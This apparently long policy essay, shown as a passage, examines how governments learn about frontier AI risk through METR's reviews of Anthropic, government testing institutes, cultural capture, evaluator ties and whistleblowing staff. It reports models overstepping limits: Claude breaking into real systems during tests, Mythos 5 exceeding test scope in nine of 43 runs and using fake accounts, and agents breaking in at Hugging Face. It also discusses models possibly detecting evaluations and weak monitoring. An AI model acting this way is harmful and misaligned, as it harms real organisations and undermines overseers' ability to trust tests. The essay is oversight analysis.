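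On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She told him that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that the decision "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

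Byrne answered the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted the reasons for not publishing commercially sensitive material but argued that a committee could still see it in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the study at all but thinks the US Congress should subpoena the company to see the full report.

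### Agreement without much reassurance

METR also reviewed the August report's separate claim that misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the private version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

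Anthropic had based its case on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that the company's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe if something did go wrong. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

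METR agreed with Anthropic, but the most useful part of its finding for officials is that the safety of Anthropic's models depended on their limited ability. That safety would end once the models became capable enough, and METR's other work that autumn suggested that they were improving at about twice their previous speed.

The private version also described examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is better evidence of a slanted picture than the wording about a factor of two, because the missing material lowered informed readers' opinion of the lab's monitoring. Nobody has shown that an official relied on the public version and overrated the monitoring.

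Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how reassuring their agreement is. Suppose a review concludes "low risk" nine times in ten when the risk is low, but also six times in ten when it is high. An official who initially thought low and high risk equally likely should be only 60 per cent confident that the risk is low after reading that conclusion.

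METR had reached a similar position in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in its staff survey as negative. METR agreed partly because its own tests had since shown that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and partly because no one had publicly reported that it could. Opus 4.6 was on sale by then. Outsiders cannot collect this kind of evidence about a model that only the lab's employees can use.

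An outside review can also lead a lab to discover problems it had missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its model Claude had reached the internet and broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Even a sincere briefing from Anthropic at the end of July would have omitted the fourth case.

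Governments have come to depend on METR too. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president stressed to a subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done. METR also partners with the UK's AI Security Institute, gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety. It may be the most widely used source on frontier AI outside the labs.

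METR's access still comes from the labs. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let METR use their internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. A lab that disliked the results could decline next time. There is no sign that this dependence has softened METR's judgements, since it has criticised Anthropic's reports three times this year, but it can only criticise what the labs let it see. If METR has made a mistake, officials in London, Brussels and Washington may well make the same one.

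### Government testers

A government laboratory could avoid some of these problems by running the models itself. The United States has one in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The voluntary framework that followed the June 2026 executive order gives officials up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it, but AI labs can release models without taking part.

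Thirty days may be enough to run a cybersecurity test dozens of times, but METR spent more than twice that long on a single question about one company, with that company's help. In early November, the technology news outlet The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore don't know who chooses the tests, whether officials get a version of the model without its safeguards, or whether a developer can object to what the testers write.

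CAISSI is also weak. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been standing in since. The centre used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, but it suddenly stopped, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may have its own reasons for this, but a stronger centre would also make officials less dependent on OpenAI.

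ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars with dummies inside, analyse the results and share the data with the public. Manufacturers, journalists and foreign regulators can all look at the same numbers. When CAISI tests a model and publishes nothing, only the people it reports to learn what it found.

Those people may now include White House staff. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office there. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more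 attention and perhaps more money. The president might hear about a dangerous model sooner, but officials who had already decided on a policy might also decide which test results anyone else hears about. Nobody has yet reported an altered finding.

A government can learn much more when it picks the test and publishes the result, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test, in which the model acted against real people and organisations. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond what the exercise allowed. The institute published its account on 4 August. Anthropic studied the same behaviour, and the two published further reports together on 23 October.

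Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training, or the newer models could be better at noticing that they are being tested. If they are noticing, their good results are weak evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use, and every government that relies on such tests has the same problem. An official with only the lab's report would not have known that the question was open.

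The test also did some harm because the models had internet access. The institute has since stopped allowing this as standard in its cybersecurity tests.

Even this institute needs the labs' cooperation. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). That month the White House wanted American officials to see new models before the British did, though it's not clear that the two were connected. Also in September, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, sent the minister for AI a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked how confident the government was that developers tested their models well enough before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

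In a written answer to Parliament on 3 December, Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). That could be true even if the institute tested only some of those models. An MP who relied on the answer would not learn that a leading lab had held one back three months earlier.

### The labs' reasons for secrecy

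Labs share less with officials and evaluators than they could, mainly because of competition, security and the risk that somebody misuses the information. Each is a reason to keep certain facts from certain people.

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's redactions in November by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up, though he admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. This argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. If AI is speeding up AI research, publishing which methods work would speed it up everywhere, including at labs that take fewer precautions, and even people who dislike Anthropic might not want that. But Byrne wrote that this explanation reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

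But a parliamentary committee does not train models, so a confidential copy could help Anthropic's rivals only if it leaked. White did not explain why the company would not offer one. Anthropic had already shown the material to a small non-profit, which makes it harder to argue that no outsider can be trusted with it.

Leaks are still a real danger. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR (2026) used to run public models, and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May attackers, perhaps the same ones, probed METR's systems and tried to get at internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. Every extra organisation that holds a lab's secrets gives attackers another target. A committee of MPs may well be easier to break into than METR, though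 a national security agency should not be.

The risk of misuse is the best reason to withhold dangerous details, such as working attack code or the steps for making a pathogen, but it is a poor reason to withhold measurements. The British institute could report that Mythos 5 had exceeded its instructions in nine of 43 runs without teaching anyone how to break into a network. Government cyber defenders also need some of the dangerous details to fix the flaws that attacks exploit. Anthropic did not cite misuse as the reason for its November redactions.

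The weakness of all three reasons is that the lab decides when they apply. METR made clear at the time that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave evidence out of its February report. In November, METR repeated the company's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. Legally required audits could let someone other than the lab decide when the reasons apply. If Anthropic agrees to Byrne's request by 11 December, his committee will be the first body outside the company, other than METR, known to have asked for the redacted passages and been allowed to read them.

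## How officials come to share insiders' assumptions

Even if Byrne's committee gets to read METR's full report, its members will still have to judge whether a doubling of speed is alarming and whether anyone could slow the labs down. No test result will settle those questions. Officials bring assumptions to such questions, some of which they pick up from the people they work with.

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how American bank regulators came to share the assumptions of the banks they supervised. In the two decades before the crash of 2007–2009, they generally took the positions that banks favoured. In 1992, for example, a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the litigation, the bank's main regulator proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. Under that rule, Citibank's late fees had to comply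 only with the law of South Dakota, where the bank had put its card business because the rules there suited it. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and she lost.

Kwak asks why officials who faced two plausible arguments so often believed the industry's. Freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee rules might have made credit cheaper, and an honest official could believe that it would. Kwak does not argue that anyone paid the regulator to free them from these rules.

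### Identity, status and relationships

Part of his answer is cultural capture, which works through ordinary human habits. People trust members of their own group more, even when an experimenter assigned the groups at random. In 2010, staff from a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial company, and a company executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the man said, and explained that he worked for the company's long-standing regulator.

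People also defer to status that is irrelevant to the question at hand. In one experiment, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, and those players got better offers in a bargaining game. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and several Nobel laureates in economics favoured the free markets that banks wanted. Relationships matter too, because it is hard to disappoint someone you will see again next week. Kwak quotes a blogger, Steve Randy Waldman, who felt "corrupted, a little" after a friendly briefing at the Treasury, though it offered no material benefit beyond cookies.

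Cultural capture is harder to undo than bribery or persuasion by evidence, because the official doesn't know that his trust in the speaker is part of why he is convinced. A bribed official knows what he is selling and would switch sides for a better offer. Better evidence would change the mind of an official persuaded by evidence, who should also find an argument just as convincing from a stranger. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice-chairman and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and policy did not change.

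Cultural capture is almost impossible to prove in a particular case. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) concedes that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them. Kwak had already written in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (Kwak, 2013) that the hard part was telling cultural capture from ideology. In banking, for example, presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who already wanted lighter rules before they met a bank lobbyist. An experiment could give officials the same claim from a chief executive and from a trade unionist, but Kwak doubts that such methods are practical for real policy.

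Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble the people they regulate and know them socially, where the industry has prestige and a social purpose, and where the issues are technical and it is hard to say who will benefit. Frontier AI meets most of these conditions. The labs say they are working to cure diseases, their chief executives are famous, and even experts disagree about what the next model will do. Elected politicians, few of whom have worked in software, resemble lab insiders less than the technical staff who advise them do.

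### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for shared assumptions in 15 hours of testimony from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped passages by theme and found that industry witnesses and senators both expressed the ideas that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American interests and values.

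At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he hoped AI tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added that current systems could not yet do these things. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating that qualification.

Leach's other examples are less clear. Senator Dick Durbin still hedged, speaking of AI's "positive potential" and what drug companies could do with it. Stuart Russell, who had signed the open letter calling for a pause, gave the most extravagant figure in the hearings, a value of at least $14 quadrillion if researchers succeed in building human-level AI.

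On inevitability, Altman described a choice between releasing AI gradually, so that society could adjust, and building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once. He did not include the option of not building it. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush. Two of the three witnesses at that hearing, Russell and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had signed the letter calling for one, so he had certainly encountered the opposing view. His forecast was right. But when a senator in charge of AI legislation predicts that there will be no pause, he makes one a little less likely.

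The order of events gives some reason to doubt that senators learned these assumptions from the witnesses. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia told the third hearing that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. Dally also wanted to preserve America's lead in AI, and Senator Chris Coons had already worried at the first hearing about China building its ruling party's values into the technology. Insiders may have reached the senators earlier, in private meetings or through the press, but it is at least as likely that senators and witnesses were both repeating what people in Washington were already saying.

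Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Her text gives 21 witnesses in one place and 16 in another, ten of them from industry. The list in her appendix has 21 names:

| Hearing | Witnesses | Technology industry only | Partly or formerly industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for Artificial Intelligence | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Principles for Regulation | 3 | 1 | 1 |
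| Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The Future of Journalism | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Election Deepfakes | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Insiders' Perspectives | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| All six | 21 | 8 | 5 |

Eight of the 21 witnesses, or 38 per cent, came from corporations. That is far above the 9 per cent for all congressional witnesses, but it is not overwhelming. Only Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei spoke for companies whose main business was building frontier models, and three of the eight ran smaller firms invited to discuss deepfakes. Leach's description fits the first three hearings better, since seven of the nine witnesses there had some industry affiliation. Most of the senators' remarks that she quotes also come from those hearings.

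She coded everything herself, without a second reader, and does not count how often senators challenged a claim. She also starts from a critical position, writing that AI models copy rather than learn and that the technology will never live up to the industry's promises. Progress since the hearings has borne out some of what she treats as hype. By September 2026 Anthropic was saying that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development work, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*. Senators who believed in 2023 that the systems would soon become much more capable were right, whoever they got the idea from. The promises about cancer and the climate remain unfulfilled.

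The assumption about national competition has lasted longest. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls one version of it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that the national security problems are real but require stronger rules.

In September 2026 the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. President Trump answered, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This time he plainly did not take his view from the heads of the labs. One explanation, from Kwak's theory, is that a prestigious idea can survive after some of its promoters have changed their minds. There are also simpler explanations: Trump may always have believed it, rising AI shares were supporting the stock market, and he was hearing from other insiders. He told Nvidia's chief executive,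 Jensen Huang, that talk of an AI takeover was "a hoax". Two weeks later Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, described the president and the industry as having "co-signed" the same enormous bet.

### Safety testing as a reason to wait

Officials can also absorb an assumption about what a safety rule should look like. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that labs' technical safety work steers governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who pointed out in 2003 that programmers could use code to avoid the burdens of a law, as file-sharing networks did with copyright. Wu contrasted this with lobbying, which reduces those burdens by changing the law. Yew and Judge think that safety techniques can also reduce them in this way.

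The main example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Labs tie these tests to "if-then commitments", promises to add particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular level of ability. The companies describe the tests as rigorous, which supports relying on the commitments, but they also describe the science of testing as new, which supports waiting to write it into law. OpenAI stressed how young the science was in a response to an official consultation in 2023, and Amodei argued in 2024 that its immaturity was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early" in California. Governments and universities then fund more research on testing, which makes the tests look more authoritative and allows binding rules to be postponed until the next round of results.

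*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the end point of this process, in which labs under voluntary commitments define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard, and interpret the results. In *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, critics at the AI Now Institute take the US government's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that officials had accepted industry expertise as their guide. They contrast this with much of the industry's fight against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed some basic documentation and review requirements.

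A safety case is a developer's structured argument that its system is safe enough to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which favours this approach, notes that developers know more than regulators and may be better at identifying good practices. It adds that regulators who never have to specify those practices may build up less expertise of their own. A regulator could then review safety cases competently for years and still be unable to say what a lab should have done instead.

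There is little direct evidence that officials have absorbed the labs' framing. Yew and Judge's most striking case is minor. The European Parliament's archive unit wrote that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with AI feedback guided by written principles, "ensures" that the AI follows the rules. No training method ensures that, so officials had again stated a lab's hope as fact. Yew and Judge also note that Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and that the final law exempts much of it. But universities and volunteer programmers had their own reasons to want the exemption.

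Yew and Judge say they are not claiming the techniques fail, and much of their argument would hold even if the techniques worked perfectly, which makes it difficult to test. On their account, a lab that tests its models is shaping regulation and one that doesn't is reckless, and they describe no behaviour that would count against the theory. The claim that the science is immature is also true. METR, which has no model to sell, was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk at Anthropic. Governments have also adopted binding rules, including California's SB 53, despite the argument for waiting. Comparing which laws the labs support would be a better test. If Yew and Judge are right, labs should welcome laws that copy their existing practices and resist laws that would stop a release.

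### A small and close-knit field

Kwak thought the movement of staff between agencies and banks helped create a shared outlook, whether or not officials hoped for a better salary. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. With so many people changing jobs, he argued, regulators and bankers were really the same people at different points in their careers, and even an official who never meant to leave would have friends in banking. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for AI, but individual careers show how people move between government and the labs.

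Some career paths run from investment firms to the White House. David Sacks, the investor who spoke to Trump before Trump postponed the May signing, had been the administration's "AI czar". Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI, and has since left that role. Others link labs, evaluators and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research centre from which METR grew, and then led AI safety at the US government's testing institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

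Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a Georgetown University centre, and AI programme director at the charitable funder Longview Philanthropy (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator.

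None of these moves shows that anyone's judgement changed. Someone who leaves Anthropic for METR may do so to criticise labs, and will know which questions to ask. Sacks and Krishnan worked for a president who rejected the labs' request for legislation.

Most experts have ties to AI labs because few places teach the subject. Only the companies that train frontier models can give someone daily experience of them, so people who understand how a lab works have usually worked in one or with one. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field had always been small and close-knit, and that lab employees were well suited to evaluating models. Similarly, Kwak quotes an employee of the agency that oversaw offshore drilling, who said that almost all its inspectors in Louisiana had worked for oil companies on the platforms they now inspected, and that they had grown up in the same towns.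 A government that refused to hire anyone with lab ties would lose most of the people able to read a lab's safety report critically.

### The September dispute over effective altruism

Sometimes people share the outlook of a network that spans many organisations, rather than that of a single company. One such network is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. It grew out of a pledge that two Oxford philosophers started in 2009, asking people to give a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Many of its members later came to see advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

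Many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hoping to make AI safe (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though Amodei has not called himself an effective altruist.

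The dispute began in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators such as METR permanent, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Administration officials were already attacking lab leaders for wanting to slow down. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", its under secretary Emil Michael called the thinking behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

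Critics then turned to the evaluators. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a partisan attack by Foundation for Freedom Online, called METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator and complained that its chief executive had supported open borders. More relevantly, Curi reports that METR had investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that one of the lead investigators is married to Christiano. METR replied that Christiano had joined OpenAI's board after the investigation ended, and that it takes no funding from frontier labs.

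*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that an accountant with similar ties to the people under audit, such as having lived with or dated them, would have to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

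Bak-Coleman objects to the funding behind the AI Evaluator Forum's members, twelve organisations that want labs to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He found that, with a few exceptions, wealthy investors in AI companies also fund the charities that support these evaluators. He judges them by METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable, fully informed outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He compares the arrangement to an oil-industry safety inspector being paid by a charity that oil investors had set up.

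Comparing METR to an oil investor's charity is fair as far as appearances go. Appearances matter because an evaluator cannot reassure the country if half of it distrusts the evaluator. But the comparison is less useful for predicting METR's behaviour, since an oil investor's charity would be expected to go easy on oil companies, whereas METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's risk reports. Bias is more likely to affect which dangers officials hear about, as with the congressional fellows Open Philanthropy paid for.

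The movement's members are also alike in other ways, which may affect what they overlook. In a 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum, respondents were 69 per cent male and 75 per cent white, with an average age of 32.

None of this means their fear of AI is unfounded. A Politico poll that September found 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, so the worry had spread well beyond the network, although the public may have picked it up from the same people. Nolan and Forlini describe the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit concern about AI before it could lead to legislation. The evaluators' ties are real, but some of the people pointing them out would object to any evaluator.

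Some White House officials thought the existing evaluators were too close to the top AI companies, yet the White House wanted the industry to police itself. "These people are not 12-year-olds," one official told Curi. According to Curi, the official thought the companies had the most expertise.

Other candidates would bring different problems. Elon Musk, who runs a lab himself, suggested that American and Chinese labs review one another's models. Krishnan proposed John Carmack, a celebrated programmer. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems, and its head of AI, Eric Syphard, says that many existing evaluations measure performance but not how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. His firm is further from effective altruism than METR is, but it has a commercial interest in keeping its clients.

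## Why dissenting lab staff are hard to hear

Evaluators such as METR and Booz Allen see what the labs agree to show them. Lab staff see much of the rest in their everyday work. They may know which tests a team dropped to make a launch date, whether anyone reads the alerts from a monitoring system, or how sure a colleague was of a reassuring paragraph when she wrote it. A company representative can describe the safeguards truthfully without mentioning any of this.

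Staff also know how far their colleagues' private opinions differ from the company's public one. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, a colleague wrote in an internal chat, "This is what we've all been saying". The New York Times saw the message, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Until then, staff had mostly discussed their concerns on internal channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners.

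### What keeps staff quiet

Technology companies commonly make staff sign confidentiality terms, and a lab has good reasons to stop an engineer from publishing its training methods. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI went further, asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, and those who refused risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. After the press coverage, OpenAI released former staff from the promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause.

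While the terms were in force, officials could not tell whether a former employee was silent because he had no complaint or because he had signed. This is Dye's problem again, except that here the contract kept people from saying why they were silent.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

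Equity keeps people quiet even without a clause like OpenAI's. Suppose a researcher has $4 million in shares, half of them unvested. If her public warning lowers the company's value by 1 per cent, she loses $40,000. If she is fired for it, she loses the $2 million in unvested shares. The sums have grown as the labs prepare to list their shares. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion.

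Fear for a career is harder to document, because the people it silences leave no record. The field is so small that a researcher who embarrasses one lab has only a few others to apply to, and they are unlikely to approve of what she did. Dismissals at OpenAI in 2026 show why staff might worry. In January the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) recounts. The company may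 have been right both times, but a colleague deciding whether to speak up can't know that and may reasonably assume it was retaliating.

Labs also review what staff publish. In late 2020 Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She objected and lost her job. She says she was fired, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024 partly because so many people checked the company's publications that he found it hard to write about the subjects he thought important. He considered some review reasonable and had helped to write the policy. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.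 At the current pace of progress, the lab would have replaced the model in such a paper before officials could read about it.

Finally, a worried employee may not know whom to tell. No US agency regulates frontier AI as such. The Commerce Department's testing centre examines models by agreement with the labs, so an employee who went there would be reporting her employer to its partner. The Securities and Exchange Commission takes reports about misled investors, and a member of Congress may have no staff who can tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. Much of what she knows is also a trade secret. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only if they are reporting a suspected breach of the law. The European Commission opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025, but it is also for reporting breaches of a law, in this case the AI Act.

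### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that labs hold a lot of private information about their systems' abilities and dangers, have only weak duties to share it with governments, and use confidentiality agreements to restrict the few people who could hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report crimes, but most of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve breaking the law.

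They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to suppress concerns about risk, and to let staff raise those concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for a culture of open criticism that still protected trade secrets. Their most contentious request was that companies not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. A lab could fairly object that this lets each employee decide when the other routes have failed.

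### Former insiders before the Senate

Dissent has sometimes reached lawmakers directly. On 17 September 2024, the Senate subcommittee whose AI hearings Leach studied heard from four people who had worked inside AI companies or helped to govern one. Altman had testified at the first of those hearings 16 months earlier.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most useful kind of testimony, a specific claim that someone could check. He said that for long periods, weak internal security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Company witnesses had not volunteered anything like it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the senators that the biggest gap between insiders and the public was over artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. She said the public took it for science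 fiction or marketing, while people at the labs were seriously trying to build it.

The other two witnesses had different concerns. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, argued that companies would not regulate themselves. Margaret Mitchell had co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru until February 2021, when Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its security rules. She wanted developers to show much more carefully what their systems do and for whom.

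Some evidence suggests that the episode affected legislation. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to OpenAI about its agreements in August 2024, and in May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with a group that included Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at the September hearing. The press coverage and the letters from staff probably mattered as much as the testimony, but the senators could not have written a bill about exit agreements if nobody had broken one.

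### Two resignations in the autumn of 2026

Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). After three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but raced anyway because they believed any rival would behave worse.

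*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it and thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Officials therefore learned from him what researchers believed and feared, but not of any incident they could investigate.

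Neither company responded immediately to the Associated Press. Two people still at Anthropic gave more informative replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right and that he himself put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. He added that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

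Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman endorsed it within hours, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). So both sides at Anthropic accepted the danger and disagreed about what to do. An official could have heard about the danger from Amodei, but if she had heard only from him, she would have had less reason to doubt that carrying on was the responsible course.

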